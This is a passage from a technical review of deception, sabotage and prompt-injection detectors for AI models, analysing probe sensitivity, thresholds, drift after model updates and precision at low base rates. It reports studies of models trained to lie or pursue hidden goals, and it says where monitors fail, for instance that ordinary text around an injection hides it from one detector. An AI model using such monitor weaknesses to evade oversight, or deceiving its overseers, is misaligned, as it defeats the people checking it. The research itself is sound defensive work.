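| Unrelated questions | 0.93 → 0.62 | 2.09 → 0.43 | 0.85 → 0.59 | 0.85 → 0.50 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely above chance, but a well-placed threshold would have given about 0.68. So roughly half of the drop from 0.85 comes from lower sensitivity and half from the threshold. This split is only illustrative, because the model with the median AUROC may not be the one with the median balanced accuracy. The calculation also assumes equal normal curves, which doesn't hold exactly, since two of the reported values for prompted lies are slightly above the maximum that assumption allows.

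Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retains the most signal. This is true of balanced accuracy, where it leads the Apollo probe by 13 points, but the two have the same median AUROC. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from a better-placed threshold.

The Apollo probe could have performed poorly even with a correctly set threshold. With a d' of 0.95 and a true false-alarm rate of 1%, a probe catches only 9% of lies and has a balanced accuracy of 0.54. Raising its balanced accuracy to 0.68 would mean accepting false alarms on about a third of honest answers. An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate needs a more sensitive probe, because moving the threshold cannot recover the loss.

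The result on prompted lies is harder to reconcile with a 1% false-alarm rate. At a d' of 1.90, that rate would give a balanced accuracy of 0.66, well below the reported 0.85. Either the threshold flagged many more honest trivia answers than Alpaca responses, or scores varied much more for lies than for honest answers. In both cases, we can infer little about how the probe behaves on other prompts from its 1% false-alarm rate on Alpaca.

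Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop by giving a Qwen model without the fine-tuning the same gender secret in its system prompt. The Apollo probe again did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its drop on the fine-tuned model is more likely due to the fine-tuning. This comparison covers only one of the behaviours.

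The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because the test includes only lies that can be detected from the reasoning. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on prompted lies by the four models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 families, which do not write out separate reasoning.

### Lies unlike those in the training data

Detectors can also lose sensitivity when the type of lie changes. Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma models to answer whether they had lied, so these detectors are whole language models rather than probes. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 (equivalent to a d' of 2.33) on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 (a d' of 0.74 to 0.95) on other types. The detectors transferred better between types of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on a model's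 denials that it could read ASCII art helped detect deliberately bad chess play, since both involve a claim of inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

Probes on small models can do even worse. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of three deception datasets had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out cases from that dataset. Over 30 tests on the other datasets, the average was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play dialogues scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on multiple-choice sandbagging, so they usually ranked the deceptive answers below the honest ones. Labels may be part of the problem, because a 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses. The labels indicate at most whether that model was deceptive, and a smaller model processing the same text may not represent the statement as false.

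*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers a reason why rankings can reverse. If a probe's training examples all come from tasks that call for truthful answers, the true answer is always also the answer the task calls for. The probe may learn either property, and the training data cannot show which. On a task that calls for a lie, a probe that has learned to detect what the task calls for will score the lie as true. Training examples in which the true answer is not the one the task calls for would remove the ambiguity, much as Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes did for formatting.

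A probe can have a high pooled AUROC and still fail on one type of lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the probe's AUROC was 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. It almost perfectly separated truthful responses from lies the model was instructed to tell, but barely distinguished them from lies the model told spontaneously. When each type of lie is compared with the same truthful responses, the pooled AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of lies of each type. If 95% of the lies have an AUROC of 1.00 and the other 5% have 0.60, the pooled AUROC is still 0.98. Spontaneous lies matter more for monitoring, because an attacker's or developer's instruction to deceive is often visible in the prompt.

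Some deception involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a witness who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account and answered that his company had had one. This was true but hid that he had had one too. Berger wrote 97 questions with three answers each, one honest, one false, and one true but misleading. Each question's honest answer is a fairly close matched negative for the other two.

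Berger trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, one version on the statements alone and the other on the same statements as replies to questions. The table shows the share of answers that each probe flagged, with d' calculated against the honest answers.

| Model and training | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | d' for lies | d' for misleading answers |
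|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% | 1.72 | 0.84 |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Gemma, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% | 1.91 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% | 2.48 | 1.98 |
| Mistral, statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 83% | 19% | 1.28 | 1.83 |

Probes trained on statements alone were about half as sensitive to misleading answers as to lies. Training the probes on dialogue closed most of the gap for Llama and Gemma. For Llama, the probe still flagged the same share of lies, but false alarms fell by two-thirds, so d' for lies rose by 0.7.

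It is less clear that the dialogue probes detect deception. Many of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat says what African predators hunt. A probe that reads the question as well as the answer may respond to this mismatch, which could be tested using honest but irrelevant answers as matched negatives. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* notes more generally that some probes described as deception probes are effectively lie detectors because of their training data.

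### Wider and better-targeted training data

Several studies suggest that narrow training data causes much of this failure. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on several styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. This training solves the style problem, but a new type of lie may differ from the training data in other ways.

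Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tried to match the probe to the type of lie. They kept the Apollo probe's design and changed the pair of system prompts, for example to contrast honesty with concealment or with lying under pressure. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. The original prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 on ten datasets. The best single alternative raised it to 0.721, and picking the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

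The last figure is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the probes after seeing the results. When they split each dataset in two, the best of 16 probes on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the match between probe and dataset is not entirely due to chance. The gain was largest on MASK questions that the model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, where AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The original probe often flagged honest answers to these questions. For example, it gave a high score to a truthful answer about the 737 MAX when the prompt asked the model to protect Boeing's reputation. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe responds to a departure from the assigned role.

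Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on this more varied data and found no overall benefit. The median balanced accuracy over their models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricts the probe to certain directions in the activations. A language model looks at the examples that score highest and lowest along each direction and judges whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. Using only the most promising directions closed 78% of the gap between a baseline and an ideal selection on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

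### A larger dataset and the same trained liars

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest favourable results. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, chosen so that the transcript itself, or common knowledge, shows that a statement is false. For example, an assistant might misreport tool output that appears earlier in the conversation. Choosing transcripts this way avoids most of the difficulty of establishing what the model believes, and they estimate that only 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Their largest probe, which they call axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

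They also changed how the probe scores a response. After the model has acted or answered, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the probe twice, once with "Yes" as the reply and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two results. An unusual format that raises both results by the same amount doesn't change the difference, so the method removes the kind of criterion shift that affected the injection probes.

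On SHADE-Arena, where agents carry out a hidden task alongside the user's, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where one of the probes on a large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the same cases they used for testing. The harmless cases included steps the sabotaging agents took before they began the hidden task. The agents' system prompt contained the same instructions during those steps, so a probe that only detected the instructions would have flagged them too.

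Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the liars that Cooney and colleagues had trained. With the model's reasoning visible, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe, so d' rises from 0.95 to 2.20. The two studies used different questions and honest answers, and only the first included the models based on Qwen 3.5. Single-layer linear probes trained on the new dataset had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers, so a large part of the improvement comes from the more complex probe.

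The reasoning in these tests states the hidden behaviour outright, so a probe can detect a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran the tests without the reasoning and added an eighth model of their own. In this version, the median AUROC was 0.91, and the probe caught a median 40% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to the 44% expected if scores for lies and honest answers were equally spread. The models' own replies to the added question separated lies from honest answers about as well as the probe did.

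The probe did worst on the model that gives wrong answers to maths questions, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation began with a maths question and the model's answer to it, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it is asked without this exchange first. If so, some of the answers labelled as lies in the first test were sincere, and the low AUROC reflects the labels and not the probe. But the added exchange also puts evidence of the behaviour into the text, which could make the lie easier to detect even if the model believed it had the goal all along.

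They designed their own model, bird-labs, to provide a matched negative for a lie. When the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about renting processors towards a fictional company and denies doing so. When the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, it does not do this, so the same denial is true. The axial probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones at the same threshold. A probe that detected only denials, or only the topic of the question, would have flagged both.

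The ranking was less accurate. True denials should have scored no higher than honest answers about other goals, for an AUROC of 0.5, but the AUROC was 0.745. Something other than a current lie therefore raises their scores, perhaps the topic or a trace of the goal that remains on the free tier.

The thresholds from the training data were less reliable than the rankings. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 5% of honest training cases, using the score for the reply "Yes" alone, without the subtraction that cancels shifts. They then tested these thresholds on politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe caught at least 86% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. This test left out the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge had rated as neither fully truthful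 nor maximally deceptive.

On the Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, the probe's threshold flagged most of the honest answers as well. The threshold had the opposite problem for a simpler linear probe on Kimi K3, where it flagged at most 17% of the deceptive answers. In another test, where a hint led models to contradict their earlier answers, the axial probe and a second probe that reads many tokens flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers on the two smallest models, although the intended rate was 5%.

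## Keeping a threshold valid when inputs or the model change

On the smallest models, Hollinsworth and colleagues' thresholds failed because honest answers to the new questions scored higher than those in the training data. Scores on harmless inputs can also shift when a developer updates the model that the probe reads. In either case, the operator has to check whether the threshold is misplaced or the probe has lost sensitivity, because resetting the threshold fixes only the first problem.

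### Setting a threshold without labelled attacks

Kale and Vishwanath compared three thresholds, none of which requires labelled attacks from the application where the probe will run.

The simplest threshold is the default of 0.5. Using it means assuming that the probe's output is an accurate probability on the new inputs and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. It isn't chosen to give a particular false-alarm rate. In applications seen during training, the standard injection probe sent a median of 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check at this threshold. At one second each, those checks would take about 88 hours. The probe trained on matched negatives sent 74,000.

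An operator can instead set the threshold at the score that 1% of the harmless training traffic exceeds. This assumes that the highest scores for harmless traffic are about the same in the new application. They were different for the text-only filter, so this threshold missed most of the successful attacks there.

Setting the threshold on the application's own harmless traffic avoids that assumption but requires a sample that represents future traffic and contains almost no attacks. If attacks make up 2% of the sample and score higher than everything else, a threshold that flags the top 1% misses half the attacks.

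The choice of threshold can change which probe looks better. In new applications, the standard probe stopped a median 80% of successful attacks with the training threshold, and the matched-negative probe stopped 82%. With thresholds set on the application's own traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% and the matched-negative probe stopped 74%.

Wherever the scores come from, they must be for the same unit that raises the alarm, unlike the Apollo probe's pooled token scores. The target rate should reflect how rare attacks are.

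### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A threshold based on few harmless cases can miss its target by chance. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of cases needed to limit this risk. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores and raises an alarm only above it. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m scores happened to fall below the point that 5% of harmless scores exceed. The chance of this is 0.95^m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. In general,

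m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a limit of 10% requires 29 cases, a limit of 1% requires 299, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. These numbers concern false alarms only, and a threshold that meets the limit may still catch few attacks.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same distribution as later traffic. Gao's test on AgentDojo shows what can happen when the second assumption fails. The probe read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations after an injected tool output and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. Using 100 harmless calibration cases, Gao set a threshold that should have kept the false-alarm rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test cases, the probe's false-alarm rate was 18.7%, and that of a monitor that also used the visible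 text was 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of a rate at least that high.

Each of Gao's cases covered ten attempts at the same task. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, so the false-alarm rate per case can be far higher than the rate per attempt.

### What a model update does to a fixed threshold

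In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes that flag harmful prompts. They trained each probe on one version of an open model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the unchanged probe and threshold to the next version's activations. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on two datasets, which gave 18 results.

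The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten results, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058. The table shows the largest rise and the only large fall, both for 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. d' and c are calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates, and the last false-alarm rate is estimated from the reported ratio.

| Model version | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | AUROC |
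|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base v0.1 | 39.6% | 1.01% | 2.06 | +1.29 | 0.917 |
| Instruct v0.1 | 79.1% | 15.12% | 1.84 | +0.11 | 0.911 |
| Instruct v0.1, new probe and dataset | 73.8% | about 1% | 2.96 | +0.84 | 0.978 |
| Instruct v0.2 | 36.5% | about 0.06% | 2.92 | +1.80 | 0.973 |

After the first update, harmless and harmful prompts both scored higher. If harmless scores are normally distributed and their spread stayed the same, their average rose by z(0.1512) − z(0.0101), or 1.29 standard deviations. The hit rates imply that the average harmful score rose by 1.07 of its own standard deviations. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of the prompts, so it doesn't change AUROC.

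The second update had the opposite effect, halving the hit rate while d' barely changed. An operator could easily overlook this, because the only visible sign is fewer alarms.

Eight of the ten large rises came from a first group of nine results, mostly for updates from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The other two came from a second group of nine later-stage updates. This doesn't show that instruction tuning caused the rises, because models in the first group read raw text, while nearly all those in the second read prompts in their chat format. Shire and Kim also set a selection rule in advance for the second group but not for the first.

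They did find a difference between kinds of training when they fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves. The false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on Alpaca's general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The safety training appears to have moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful, although each figure comes from a single training run.

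### The role of the mean and the spread

A shift in the average does not explain most of the changes. Shire and Kim's two-moment model also accounts for the spread. It takes the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, and converts each old score:

modelled score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

The share of modelled scores that reach the old threshold is the modelled false-alarm rate. The conversion keeps the shape of the original distribution, so the scores don't have to be normal. A wider distribution puts more harmless prompts above the threshold even if the average stays the same. In the Mistral example, a rise of 1.03 standard deviations in the average with a 25% wider spread would give the same 15.12% false-alarm rate as a rise of 1.29 with no change in spread.

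For the later-stage updates, Shire and Kim tested the model at 63 combinations of update and layer. In 90.5% of them, the modelled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. Many of these rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed more, the model came within that factor in 17, while a version that used only the shift in the average did so in 9. In the first group of updates, the model did so in 103 of 120 cases and the average-only version in 32. The model can explain the changes but cannot forecast them, because it needs scores from after the update.

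The same shift in scores raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. If every harmless score rises by half a standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 12.6%, a 1% rate becomes 3.4% and a 0.1% rate becomes 0.48%, nearly five times the target. When Shire and Kim raised the target from 1% to 5%, the number of thresholds whose false-alarm rate at least doubled fell from ten to five.

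### Checks after an update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) proposed judging probes by AUROC. Shire and Kim combined two of Duan's criteria into a rule that flags an update if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. They compared this rule with checks that need only the harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

One of these checks estimates the false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores, before and after the update, assuming normal curves:

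estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

T is the threshold, and the check flags an update if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. A simpler check counts how many stored prompts reach the threshold before and after the update. A third check uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between two sets of scores.

The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first group. A combination counts as damaged if the false-alarm rate on separate harmless prompts rose or fell by at least a factor of two. Each check is itself a detector, so its d' and c can be calculated in the usual way.

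| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% | not measurable | not measurable |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% | 2.66 | −0.06 |
| Count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% | 2.73 | −0.16 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% | 1.93 | −0.86 |

The general test catches slightly more damage because it raises alarms more readily, but it is less sensitive than the two checks based on the false-alarm rate. It responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including changes among low scores that bring no prompt near the threshold.

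The AUROC rule does detect a different fault, a decline in the probe's ability to separate the classes. Duan tested probes for harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data and refusals on two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still there but the old probes no longer detected it reliably. Shire and Kim's fine-tuning lowered AUROC much less, and they could not tell whether the model, the data, the task or the amount of training explained the difference. An operator therefore needs to check both AUROC and the false-alarm rate after an update.

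### Re-setting the threshold on stored prompts

If only the threshold is wrong, the operator can run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each result in the first group. On separate harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The method needs no new labels, but it needs the text of the prompts, because the operator can't set the new threshold from their old scores.

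Re-setting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate but cannot restore lost sensitivity. After the Mistral update in the first two rows of the earlier table, the hit rate on harmful prompts fell from 39.6% before the update to 35.1% at the new threshold on the first dataset, and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the second. For the other updates in this group, the hit rate stayed close to its old value or rose.

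Stored prompts must also resemble the traffic that the probe will screen. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms rose by a factor of only 1.2 on the ordinary test prompts but 2.2 on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound unsafe. A similar pattern appeared in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), which moved probes from base models to successors trained by distillation, meaning on another model's outputs. In the four cases where the internal directions had rotated most, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. But Shire and Kim point out that, at the default threshold, the transferred probes flagged more of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

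Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier substitute. Shire and Kim chose a new threshold that flagged the same share of all traffic as the old one. This worked if 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When harmful prompts rose to 5% of traffic, they took up most of the fixed quota of alarms, and the threshold became so strict that on one dataset it caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

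A probe's threshold still needs to be re-set after the activations are realigned. Duan learned a mapping from the updated model's activations back to the old model's, using the same unlabelled prompts on both, and it repaired all 111 probes that needed repair by the AUROC criteria. Shire and Kim tested two versions of this method with the old threshold. In the first group of nine results, the false-alarm rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine with one version and in six with the other.

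### When the inputs change

Changes in the inputs, even in length alone, can shift scores when the model stays the same. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that scores a document in many short windows and uses the highest score. The detector's AUROC was still 0.998 for documents of 2,000 words, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 the false-alarm rate rose with length. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of at least one. This calculation treats the windows as independent, so the real figure is probably lower. To keep the rate per document at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.0025%.

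A new type of input can also reduce sensitivity. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three detectors that read text instead of activations. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections and kept it fixed. In one test, the attacks were instructions at the end of an email or table that told the model to change its output, for example by translating or encoding it. The detectors missed 69% to 97% of these attacks.

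Such miss rates could come from a threshold that is too strict for the new inputs or from a loss of sensitivity. Biswas separated the two explanations by re-tuning each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless emails and tables. The last row of the table gives results for a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that was asked whether each input contained an injection.

| Detector | Attacks missed at the old threshold | Harmless documents flagged | AUROC | Attacks missed after re-tuning |
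|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 | 99.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 | not reported |

For the three text detectors, the old threshold was too lax, and correcting it made them miss even more attacks. ProtectAI v2 flagged harmless documents more often than attacks, so its d' was −0.24. No threshold gives these detectors both few false alarms and a useful hit rate, so they need better training.

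In another experiment, ProtectAI v2 gave a set of instructions an average score of 0.60 when they were surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 when they were surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text. Ordinary text around an injection can therefore hide it from this detector.

The judge ranked attacks well but raised almost no alarms. Biswas attributes its misses entirely to the threshold, which overstates the threshold's role if the operator can accept only 1% false alarms. An AUROC of 0.909 corresponds to a d' of 1.89 if scores for attacks and benign inputs have equal spread, and that would give a hit rate of 33% at 1% false alarms. Calculating d' from the judge's hits and false alarms instead gives 2.23 and a hit rate of 46%, although this estimate rests on a single false alarm. Re-tuning the threshold would probably help considerably, but at 1% false alarms the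 judge would still miss more than half of the attacks.

Liu found both kinds of fault when comparing detectors on agents' tool outputs. At their default thresholds, Sheltron flagged 4.4% of harmless τ-bench outputs and ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9%. With thresholds reset to flag 1% of harmless outputs, Sheltron caught 95.2% of the injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 10.1%. Sheltron mainly needed a stricter threshold, while ProtectAI v2 could not distinguish the attacks well at any usable threshold. Across all the detectors, false-alarm rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67. The correlation was only 0.28 for hit rates at 1% false alarms, so results on one agent benchmark are a better guide to false alarms on another than to detection.

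An operator who screens several sources can measure in advance how well one threshold suits them all. *Gate AI* (2026) finds, for each source, the threshold that gives the target false-alarm rate, subtracts the shared threshold from it, and reports the standard deviation of the differences. A large value means some sources need their own thresholds.

### Diagnosing a change in alarms

The operator should first measure the false-alarm rate on harmless cases from the new setting, since this requires no attacks. If some labelled attacks are also available, the operator can use AUROC to check whether the probe's ranking of cases has changed. The operator can then reset the threshold and compare the new hit rate with the old one at the same false-alarm rate, to see how much of the problem a new threshold can solve.

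The hit rate can be poor even when AUROC is stable if a few harmless cases score very high. Training for the relevant part of the ROC curve may then help, but the evidence is mixed. Gao trained a refusal-prediction probe to rank cases well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, hits rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version designed for a 5% false-alarm rate reduced hits from 71.9% to 57.4%.

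Changes in the table are relative to the original validation. The false-alarm and hit rates are for the old threshold unless otherwise noted in the row.

| AUROC | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Higher | Higher | All scores rose relative to the threshold | Re-set the threshold on harmless cases from the new setting |
| Stable | Lower | Lower | All scores fell relative to the threshold | Re-set it in the same way, which will lower it |
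| Lower | Stable | Lower | True cases now score closer to harmless ones | Retrain on the new kind of true case; after a model update, try realignment first; then re-set the threshold |
| Lower | Higher | Stable | Harmless cases now score closer to true ones | Add matched negatives to the training data, then re-set the threshold |
| Stable | On target after re-setting | Still too low | A few harmless cases score very high, or the probe was never sensitive enough for this target | Inspect the highest-scoring harmless cases and add similar ones to training, or accept more false alarms |
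| Below 0.5 | Any | Any | The probe ranks harmless cases above true ones | Check the labels and look for a shortcut in the training data, then retrain |
| Unknown, with no labelled true cases | Off target | Unknown | The threshold is wrong, and sensitivity may have changed too | Re-set the threshold, then collect true cases to measure the hit rate |

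## From hit and false-alarm rates to the share of alarms that are right

A probe's precision is the share of its alarms that are right. It depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of screened cases that contain what the probe is meant to detect. An operator who has set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless cases knows the false-alarm rate, but still needs the other two rates to work out the precision.

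### Precision and the base rate

Let p be the base rate. Out of all the cases screened, the probe correctly flags a share pH and wrongly flags a share (1 − p)F. Every alarm belongs to one of these two groups, so

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Suppose a probe has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what happens when it screens a million cases.

| Base rate | True cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
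|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The probe separates true cases from harmless ones equally well in every row. Its d' is 3.97 and, if the scores have equal spread in both groups, its AUROC is 0.998. Neither depends on the base rate, because H is calculated only from true cases and F only from harmless ones.

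Dividing the correct alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is right:

odds = [p / (1 − p)] · (H / F)

An alarm from this probe multiplies the odds that the target is present by 95. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 95:99. For rare targets, reducing false alarms raises precision far more than catching the last few true cases. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% raises precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% raises it to 16%. To make half the alarms right, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.095%.

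### Why precision on a test set can mislead

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of true cases than real traffic does. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors judged whether a researcher had deliberately corrupted a project. They raised the alarm in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones, so 64% of their alarms were right. If only 1% of projects were sabotaged and both rates stayed the same, 10,000 audits would produce about 55 correct alarms and 3,435 false ones, so only 1.6% of alarms would be right.

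Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the same effect with a detector that looks for economic announcements in sudden price moves of stock-index futures. Official calendars show which detections are real. On the US central bank's meeting days, every candidate was a real announcement, so precision had to be 100%. On first Fridays, when 82% of candidates were real, it was 91%. On a third set of dates, when only 10.5% were real, it was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula gives and far below the 95.5% that averaging the first two figures would predict.

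Huang and colleagues argue that hit and false-alarm rates transfer between settings, although precision does not. This is too optimistic for injection detectors, because their false-alarm rates in Liu's tests varied widely between kinds of harmless text. An operator needs to know both the probe's false-alarm rate on the traffic it will screen and the base rate of injections in that traffic.

The false-alarm rate used to calculate precision should come from ordinary harmless traffic. Matched negatives show what a probe responds to, but they are deliberately more difficult than most traffic. For defences against impersonation in calls, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) likewise recommends calculating precision from ordinary harmless interactions. It also suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks make up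 a larger share of cases.

### The best threshold for a rare target

The best threshold depends on the base rate and the cost of each kind of error. For a case with a given score, the likelihood ratio is how common that score is among true cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. Multiplying it by p/(1 − p) gives the odds that the case is true. Ignoring a true case incurs the cost of a miss, and flagging a harmless case incurs the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore cheaper on average when

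likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] · [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Call the right-hand side β. If both sets of scores are normal with equal spread and the harmless average is 0, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is d'·x − d'²/2. Setting this equal to ln β gives a threshold of d'/2 + ln β/d'. The midpoint between the averages is d'/2, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d'

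The next table applies this to a probe with a d' of 3.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | +1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | +0.76 | 77% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.00 | 93% | 6.7% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1 | +2.30 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100 | +0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |

If misses and false alarms count equally and the base rate is 1%, the best threshold misses half of the true cases, even though the probe is good. A neutral criterion (c = 0) would produce about 66,800 errors per million cases, nearly all of them false alarms, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would make 10,000. An operator can therefore be right to want a strong bias against raising alarms.

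Low precision isn't necessarily a fault either. The second and last rows have almost the same threshold, but precision is 40% in the second and 6% in the last. The operator in the last row accepts about 15 false alarms for each correct alarm because a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

Operators rarely write down how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm, but one can sometimes infer it. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes, they gave the miss rate on attacks a weight of 5 and the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50. Their validation data contained only these two kinds of error, so the weights amount to a β of 10. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the weights would imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 10,000 were, the ratio would be about 1,000.

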